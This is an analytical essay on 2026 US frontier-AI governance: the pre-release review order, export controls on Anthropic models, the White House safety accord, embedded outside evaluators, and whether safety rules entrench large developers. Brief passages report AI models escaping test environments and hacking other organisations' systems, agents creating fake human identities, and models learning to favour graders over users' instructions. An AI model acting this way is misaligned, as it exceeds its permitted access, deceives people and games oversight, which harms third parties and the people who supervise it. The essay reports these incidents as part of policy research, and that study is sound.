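The order does not define a trusted partner or set a date by which anyone else may use the model. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, as Just Security points out, so the public could wait much longer. Some news reports wrongly described the period as a review before public release. The Treasury and other agencies were to work out a "voluntary framework" for this process "with AI developers", the only outside group the order mentions.

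The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have demanded approval anyway, because he cited no statute that would allow it.

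Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the company withdrew both. The export controls also ended public access inside the United States, probably because a developer that sells a model online cannot easily keep out foreign users. Anthropic added safeguards, and both models returned on 1 July, after 19 days (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

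OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while those controls were in force. In its 26 June announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

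Altman's remark is unusually direct evidence that OpenAI would have released the model to everyone without the request, which delayed that release by about 12 days. The limited preview resembled the trusted-partner stage of the June order, although the agencies had not yet finished the framework. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had noted what happened to Anthropic. That inference is reasonable because the two events were only two weeks apart, but OpenAI also sells to the government and might have agreed to the request without Anthropic's example.

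The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details, but officials were still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons do not apply to the procedure, such as who decides, how long they have to decide and how a developer can object.

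Critics from different political camps describe the result as licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued on the day of OpenAI's preview that the order had in effect created a compulsory system for approving models, and that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew the requirements. The left-leaning Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that together the steps amount to one. "Licensing" is a fair word for what happened to these two companies in June. But two cases in one month are a small sample, and whether the word fits later releases depends largely on a framework that the public cannot read.

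### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The text, which Trump posted on Truth Social, has one page of terms and one of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

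*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of controls and audits that the companies promised. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now the accord creates no legal duties, and Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves.

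One promise, made in response to recent incidents, is that the companies will make sure their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the systems meant to contain them.

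The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which had adopted its charter in October. The companies agreed to set up their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for board reviews. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Accounts of the December meeting list SpaceX, also a Musk company, in place of xAI.

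| Promise | What an outsider could check | What an outsider could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Failures, if the company or a victim reports them | Whether the controls work the rest of the time |
| An internal team that tests the controls and sees that problems get fixed | Whether the company announces a team by 31 December | Whether the team can overrule product managers |
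| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Who the auditor is and when the company hired it, if the company discloses this | What the auditor examined and found |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the other layers | Who sits on the committee, if the company discloses this | What the committee learned and did about it |
| Regular meetings to set standards | Whether standards appear, and what they require | Which company proposed or resisted each one |

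The December dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 White House pledges. By January, outsiders should be able to ask each company who its auditor is and treat silence as a bad sign. Judging the quality of the audit will be much harder, since the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies decide how far their own oversight extends.

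Minimum standards could reduce that freedom, for example by listing the records an auditor must see and the time a company has to fix a serious fault. But they could also restate the four layers with little added detail. The companies will probably have a large part in writing them, since they have promised to meet and set standards. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose firm sells such assessments, asks who will audit the auditors.

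### What a licence would add

The US government also decides whether drug companies may sell potentially dangerous products, but it does so under a detailed statute.

| | Drug approval under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | The statute lists the grounds for refusing a drug | Classified tests, and no public standard for release |
| Equal treatment | The same grounds apply to every applicant | Export controls for Anthropic, a request to OpenAI |
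| Reasons given | The regulator has to explain a refusal to the applicant and offer a hearing | General concerns about security, with no public account of what would settle them |
| Appeal | A company can go to a federal appeals court | Nothing to appeal after a request, and limited review of export controls |
| Reporting to the legislature | The regulator reports to Congress every year on its reviews | Senators had to write and ask for information |

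The right to appeal may matter most, because it gives officials a reason to get the other points right. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the statute that companies generally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic could still have argued that the controls were unconstitutional, but a case would have taken far longer than the 19 days the models were unavailable. OpenAI had even less to challenge in court, because it had agreed to the limits.

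Officials may have treated the two models differently because of timing. Fable was already public when they became worried, so they needed a legal power to remove it, whereas GPT-5.6 had not launched and a request was enough. Or they may have been harsher on a company they disliked. Officials have not published criteria that would let outsiders compare the two models and judge which explanation is right, so each company has to guess the reason for its treatment.

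A statute can allow urgent action, although officials could object that legislation is too slow for models that change every few months. Drug law lets the health secretary suspend an approval immediately if there is an imminent hazard, provided that the company gets prompt notice and a quick hearing. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a similar power to restrict an AI model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a power for Congress to reverse the decision. The order, the controls and the request all lacked these protections, and adding them would not require officials to wait before acting.

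A statute would not rule out capture, since the Civil Aeronautics Board operated under one and still kept new trunk airlines out. But the public could see what the board was doing, and Congress eventually took away its power to block new airlines.

### Who gains from discretion

Giving officials discretion favours companies that can talk to them. Under the June order, trusted partners get a new model before their competitors, which could give them a head start in repairing their software or building products. Because there are no criteria for choosing partners, applicants have a strong incentive to cultivate the agencies. Within a day of the order, the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies "proactively", according to Just Security. Just Security argues that leading developers may prefer this system to a comprehensive law if they are confident of their access to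 the White House.

Officials could use informal control over model releases to favour some parties or companies over others. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. It also imagines a president who holds back one company's model while a competitor in which his family has invested goes ahead. No one has shown that either has happened, but the public might never find out, because officials could do either without publishing a decision or a reason.

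The government used this discretion more harshly against Anthropic while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. The National (2026) contrasted the White House's stated commitment to deregulation with its readiness to regulate this one company.

Altman publicly welcomed the June order, but three weeks later OpenAI still had to postpone its launch. Good relations with the government may have brought OpenAI gentler treatment than Anthropic received, but they did not give it control over its release.

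### Is this capture?

The case for capture is strongest on the length of the government's early access to models. According to press reports cited by Just Security, officials first planned 90 days, and cutting the period to 30 was critical to overcoming the industry's doubts. If so, industry influenced the length, which would probably have been 90 days otherwise. The reports do not show, however, that the public was worse off. Another 60 days would give officials more time to find and fix weaknesses that a model could exploit, but would also delay access for people who could use the model to defend their own systems. Without evidence on how long the tests take, the cut can be called industry influence but not yet capture.

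The export controls and the limits on GPT-5.6 are not regulatory capture, because the pressure came from the government. Arbitrary control by officials can harm the public as much as capture can, but it needs different remedies, such as published reasons for decisions and a way to challenge them in court.

The accord's weakness suits the companies, but Trump had resisted new safety rules before he signed it and might well have chosen self-policing without any lobbying. The signatories also disagree about its purpose. In Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei calls it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credits the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety. If members of Congress drop a bill and cite the accord as the reason, that would be evidence that it forestalled legislation. So far, they have kept drafting bills.

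### Three explanations

The shorter access period, the developers' role in designing the framework and an accord that lets them help set their own standards all support the view that companies shaped a weak voluntary system. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) also describes a blueprint for federal rules that OpenAI published on 2 June, while its chief executive was meeting congressional leaders. But the blueprint fits this view poorly, because it proposed writing recent and pending state laws into federal law. An OpenAI executive also told Politico that the company would push for compulsory evaluations. OpenAI may be trying to shape rules it expects anyway, but it is not asking for weak ones. Industry influence also does not explain why officials forced one leading developer to withdraw its best models and delayed another's launch.

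Those events fit better with the view that the executive branch gained leverage over the companies. After June, every developer knew that the government could remove a model from the market in a day, and that OpenAI had chosen not to provoke it. The refusal to publish the framework preserves this leverage, since a company that does not know the rules has to keep asking. However, gaining leverage does not prove that officials acted in order to get it.

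The remaining explanation is that officials faced a real danger and used the powers they had. The order followed the announcement of a model that could help attackers break into computer systems, and the tests it created focus on that ability. The controls on Anthropic's models ended once the company had added safeguards, as one would expect if the safeguards were the aim. Later in the year, three developers' disclosures about their own models made the concern harder to dismiss. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

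Congress had not given officials a power designed to restrict dangerous models, so they had to use an existing one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* lists export rules among the most promising existing powers for dealing with frontier AI, along with the Defense Production Act, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law. Congress did not write any of these to control when developers may release models.

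Security is the most convincing explanation for why officials acted in June, but it becomes less convincing the longer they keep the procedure secret. An emergency can excuse the lack of a written procedure for a few weeks, but by August the government reportedly had one, and it could have published the parts that reveal nothing about the tests. If those parts turn out to let any developer release a model by meeting stated conditions, the argument that officials mainly wanted leverage will look much weaker.

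## Evaluators chosen and paid by the companies they assess

Under the White House accord, each company is to hire its own outside auditor. A third-party evaluator, an outside body that tests a developer's models or checks its safety practices, can find problems that the developer missed or would rather not discuss. But it usually needs the developer's permission to look, and a company that controls the permission has some control over the findings. How much control depends on six questions:

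- Who selects the evaluator?
- Who pays it?
- What may it see?
- Who can edit or delay its report?
- Whom must it tell if it finds a danger?
- Who can dismiss it?

An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others. A nonprofit that takes no money from a company may still lose its access if it annoys the company, and a public laboratory with a secure budget may see only the models that developers choose to send. Factories in western India provide good evidence of how much these arrangements matter.

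### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The High Court that created the system added safeguards. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years and can lose them for filing false reports, each team may audit at most 15 factories a year, and no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

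Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors misreported pollution. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements. For particles in boiler smoke, they reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit and that 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When independent technicians measured the same pollutant, 59% of their readings were over the limit.

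The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit but the independent readings did not, which showed that the auditors had made numbers up. Accurate readings could also cluster there if plants cleaned up only as much as they had to, or if a captured regulator had set the limit where plants could just meet it, but then the independent readings would have clustered there too.

The economists then worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose the 233 at random and left the other 240 under the usual rules. The new system had four parts:

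- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

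Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of pollution readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

The new system also reduced average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between readings, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. Accurate reports mattered in Gujarat because the regulator was able and willing to act on them.

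The new system did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of smoke readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the independent measurements. Because the researchers introduced the four parts as a package, nobody can tell from the experiment which part had the largest effect, though some weaker evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, since well-paid auditors can still take bribes if nobody checks their work, and checks do little if lenient auditors continue to win customers.

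### What an honest report costs the auditor

A small calculation shows why repeat business matters so much. Let V be the profit an auditor expects from future work for a client, and a the amount by which a failing report lowers its chance of getting that work. Let c be the chance that somebody exposes a false pass, and L what exposure would cost the auditor. Lying pays if

a × V > c × L

Suppose future work is worth 20 to an auditor, a failing report lowers its chance of getting that work by 80 percentage points, and exposure of a false pass would cost it 100 because it would lose its certificate. The expected gain from a false pass is then 0.8 × 20 = 16. If the chance of exposure is 2%, the expected cost is 2, so the auditor does better by lying.

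If somebody rechecks one report in five, the expected cost of lying rises to 20, which is just enough to keep the auditor honest. But if other factories hear that the auditor is lenient and bring it business worth another 10, lying is worth 26 and the rechecks are no longer enough. Assigning auditors at random for a fixed fee removes both gains. Even a small risk of exposure is then enough to keep the auditor honest, unless the factory offers a bribe.

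Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

For an evaluator of AI models, V can be access instead of money. Even an evaluator that charges nothing needs models, records and conversations with staff, which only the developer can provide. If the developer responds to a harsh report by refusing access the next year, the evaluator can't do its work. However, L is also large, because an evaluator's influence depends heavily on its reputation for honesty. A developer that dropped a well-known evaluator after a bad report would also have to explain itself in public.

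### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage while only the company's own staff are using it, and much of the risk depends on how the company monitors the model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, cites a summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose so early in development that testing the final version could not have caught it.

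In September, after details of that incident came out, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" at Anthropic, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights than METR.

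OpenAI's programme is more restricted. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors, each with a particular subject:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring.
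- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

Government institutes give a third kind of arrangement to compare, and Britain's AI Security Institute is the clearest example.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI | Britain's AI Security Institute |
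|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects it? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff Transluce sends | The government |
| Who pays? | Anthropic provides equipment and workspace, and developers have given METR access and computing credits | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs | The taxpayer |
| What may it see? | Much of what an employee can see | Agreed models, records and staff for each subject | What developers agree to share |
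| Who can edit or delay its report? | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays | Little is public |
| Who hears about a danger? | The company, and the public through METR's reports | The company, the public and, in Transluce's case, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | The government |
| Who can dismiss it? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which can also decline to extend the pilots | Ministers, though developers can stop sharing |

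The company selects the evaluator in the first two columns, as a factory did under Gujarat's usual system. Payment is less of a problem than it was in Gujarat, at least for Transluce. Goodfire has closer commercial ties to OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. Such work can still make models safer, but the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

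### Access, redactions and delays

Altman's promise is one of the easier AI pledges to check, because the evaluators have published their terms. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to" employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee it has not approved in advance.

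OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The assessors' access still falls short of an employee's, though OpenAI's reply is reasonable for a first attempt. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's promise but has plausibly met the less demanding White House accord. He is glad that OpenAI voluntarily brought in credible evaluators.

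Anthropic's arrangement gives METR much more access, but Anthropic still controls much of what the public learns. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. But for METR's October assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator is there to see. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected its evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement.

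Apollo negotiated a useful limit on redactions. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain its working conditions as an essential part of the pilot. But an embarrassing finding will often rest on confidential information, so outsiders could not easily tell whether OpenAI had removed it to protect confidentiality or to avoid embarrassment.

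Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects the company from gossip and misunderstandings, and Apollo can still use a remark as a lead. But an employee with a worrying story and no documents may have no way of getting it into the report.

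Transluce has accepted a larger gap in what it can publish. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The public most needs an outside evaluator for these models, because nobody else outside the company can test them. The complete findings will go to the board's safety committee, which can halt a release, so the work is more useful as internal oversight than as public evidence.

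If an evaluator finds a way around a model's safeguards, publishing it immediately helps attackers, so there is good reason to let the company delay the report. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI asked in September that assessors allow time to fix problems before publication. A fixed maximum delay would prevent companies from holding back a finding until it no longer mattered.

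The arrangements are weakest on the duty to warn. Transluce can take disagreements about its access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee, but its published terms contain no duty to alert a government to an urgent danger. Anthropic's draft federal bill would have created such a duty, with a 72-hour deadline. Without such a law, an evaluator that discovers something alarming and confidential may have to choose between keeping its agreement with the company and warning a government.

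Government institutes avoid some of these problems, since no developer hires or pays them. The British institute has also shown some willingness to publish embarrassing news about itself. It disclosed in an incident report that AI agents had created fake human identities during its own security tests, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026). But public institutes can also depend on developers' goodwill, because a company that grants access can usually withdraw it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had "granted early access" to outside assessors, including the British and American institutes.

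### Unwelcome findings

Dependence on developers does not seem to have silenced these evaluators. METR has several times published work that developers disliked. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the models had become too good for most of the company's tests. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

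METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It published its original review together with one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the original to readers. If it had published only the second review, the public might never have learned how weak the first version was.

METR also questioned how Anthropic's August report had presented the research speed-up of just under two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although Anthropic considered its central estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Auditors in Gujarat had helped their clients by reporting figures just below a limit, whereas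 METR publicly questioned such a figure.

OpenAI has had unwelcome findings as well. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who campaign against building superhuman AI and so have reason to stress the danger, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, published in August, showed that things were much worse than the first announcements had implied. METR's president later gave a Senate subcommittee written evidence on the incident, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Joint research by Apollo and OpenAI found that, as training progressed, models could increasingly favour the preferences of whatever was grading them over users' instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leaders.

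METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The four companies gave METR more non-public information and editorial independence than in earlier projects. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had "the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small operations outside their developers' control, though not to make them highly robust. Assessing several companies together may make criticism easier for them to accept, because no company looks uniquely bad.

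These examples are good evidence that evaluators can criticise the companies that give them access. They are weaker evidence of how often evaluators soften or omit criticism, because nobody outside can compare the published reports with the ones evaluators would have written under other terms. Some findings are also favourable. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 generally represented the evidence clearly. Evaluators like METR can publish a finding that a risk argument is weak, but they cannot stop a company like Anthropic from going ahead.

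### Close ties and unsettled methods

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. In accounting, someone who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

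Strict rules on social ties would exclude many of the people able to evaluate a frontier model, because the field is small and they know people who build such models. But Kwak's work on bank regulators is a reason to take the objection seriously, since friends can come to share assumptions without intending to. METR's critical reviews show that closeness has not prevented disagreement about evidence, though it might still affect which questions METR thinks to ask. Disclosure helps, as would a second evaluator from outside the same social circle.

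Gyges has the stronger argument on authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank supervisor has legal powers and cannot be dismissed by the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a different difficulty. Words such as "auditing" and "verifying" assume agreement on what to measure, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In Gujarat, a second team could take the same sample at the same place and compare the numbers, but two competent AI evaluators might use different tests and honestly reach different conclusions. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that other researchers can debate it and develop standards. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging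 Face, similarly told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Regulators might be able to check evaluators even without agreed measures. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever commissions a report secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. A regulator could have a model trained with a hidden flaw, mix it in with ordinary models, and record which evaluators found it. This would test skill as well as honesty, although an evaluator who is good at finding planted flaws might still miss those that arise naturally.

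### Private regulators that compete for business

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would give private evaluators legal authority. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark is at Anthropic, so one of the two works for a company that the scheme might cover. They released the first version in 2019, however, before Anthropic existed. The scheme would work as follows:

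1. A government sets the outcomes it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or as a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by demonstrating that they can achieve those outcomes.
3. The law requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators compete for their business.
4. Each regulator writes requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations, or invents better methods.
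5. The government audits the regulators and checks whether they are achieving the outcomes.

Hadfield and Clark want to solve two problems at once. Legislatures and agencies lack the technical skill to turn their aims into detailed requirements quickly enough. Leaving the details to industry bodies is faster, but it lets private organisations decide how much risk or unfairness the public should accept. Under the proposal, elected governments would make those decisions and specialists would work out how to implement them.

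Competition among private regulators is supposed to supply the expertise and speed. A private regulator would have a reason to invest in cheaper ways to detect dangerous behaviour, because they could help it win clients. Hadfield and Clark imagine a bank's regulator building AI tools that automatically sample the bank's transactions and check its AI systems. They think the public sector is unlikely to develop such tools. A private regulator could also hold licences in many countries and adapt its service to each, so a developer wouldn't have to deal with dozens of separate agencies.

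Private regulators might compete on leniency, because the companies would choose and pay them, just as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Licensing did not solve the problem there. Gujarat's auditors also needed a certificate and could lose it for lying, but the regulator considered their reports so unreliable that its review was little more than a formality, which made false reports less likely to be caught.

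Hadfield and Clark propose stronger safeguards than Gujarat had. A private regulator would have to show results to get its licence, the government would audit it against outcomes the regulator did not choose, and further rules would protect competition and the integrity of the system. These terms are better than those in Anthropic's draft bill, which let evaluators certify themselves. Hadfield and Clark also accept that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances.

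Catastrophic risk from frontier models may be one of the harder cases, because a government can judge a regulator by outcomes only if those outcomes happen often enough to compare. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1% and a lenient one lets it rise to 1%. Over five years, the strict regulator has a 99.5% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 95% chance. The government would probably see two clean records and could not tell which regulator had allowed ten times the risk. It would have to audit methods and near misses instead, which requires technical staff, and the lack of such staff was one reason for using private regulators.

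A government could make leniency less profitable by borrowing from the Gujarat experiment, assigning regulators at random and paying them from a fund financed by developers. No regulator could then win a client by going easy on it. But random assignment would also remove the reward for the better methods that Hadfield and Clark want from competition. Accuracy bonuses could keep some of that reward, because regulators could earn more money or more assignments when repeat tests or planted flaws showed that their assessments were accurate. Regulators would then compete for the approval of whoever ran the repeat tests, so the government would have to run those tests itself or pay somebody the developers did not choose.

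## Whether safety rules entrench the largest developers

Audits, reports and security programmes cost money, and a large developer can pay for them more easily than a small one. Some critics conclude that the leading developers ask for regulation because it keeps rivals out. If the critics are right, even a sensible safety rule could leave the public with fewer companies to choose from and give a few developers more power.

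### How a company can gain from its own burden

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the theory of raising rivals' costs in 1983. A company can profit from an expense that it has to pay itself, provided that the expense hurts its competitors more. Let F be the company's cost of complying with a rule, R the sales it wins from weakened rivals, and m its profit on each dollar of those sales. The company gains if

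m × R > F

Suppose that a rule costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in sales and 10% for one with $20 million. If the large developer earns 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it has to win only $4 million in sales from its rivals to recover the $2 million.

Exempting small developers changes the result. The table uses a cut-off of $500 million in revenue, the same figure California's SB 53 uses for its most extensive requirements.

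| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 0 |
| $100 million | 2% | 0 |
| Just over $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Exempting small companies gives them a cost advantage over the largest. Medium-sized developers just above the exemption threshold are at a disadvantage, but a compliance cost of 0.4% of revenue is unlikely to decide which of them survive. If compliance cost $50 million instead, a company reaching the threshold would suddenly have to spend 10% of its revenue on it, and might prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger rival. Exemptions also carry a safety risk, because small companies can release dangerous models too.

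A rule that helps a large company may also have sincere supporters. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), described such alliances in 1983 as "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists argued for the ban publicly, and both groups got it.

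In AI, the Baptists would be people who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be developers that expect audits to hurt their rivals more than themselves. The same company, or even the same executive, can have both motives, so it is more useful to look for parts of a rule that its stated purpose does not explain than to try to separate the motives. In 1977, for example, Congress in effect made new coal-fired power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. This requirement protected producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states and was not necessary for clean air.

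### The accusation against Anthropic and OpenAI

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and still advises President Trump, is the most prominent person to accuse leading developers of seeking protection. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would displace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thinks liability and market pressure already discipline them.

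The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives a fuller version of the argument. Its author, conservative columnist Erick Erickson, says Claude wrote almost all of it at his request. The column points out that audits are a fixed cost, which favours large companies, while liability grows with the harm a product does. It notes that Amodei's September essay proposed audits but did not mention product liability. It also argues that people who invested in Anthropic fund many of the groups calling for regulation, and that those groups would supply the regulator's experts.

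The point about fixed costs is sound, and the funding ties are a good reason for a regulator to disclose its advisers' interests. The column's prediction that an approval process based on model size would favour Anthropic over start-ups is less convincing, because a size threshold would normally put the burden on Anthropic and exempt most start-ups.

A more serious complaint comes from defenders of open-weight models, whose weights are published so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Start-ups can build on these models without paying to train their own. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that Sacks said two American companies, Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, had started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. He warned that treating Chinese models as tainted by intellectual property theft would deter American developers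 from using them, and said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition".

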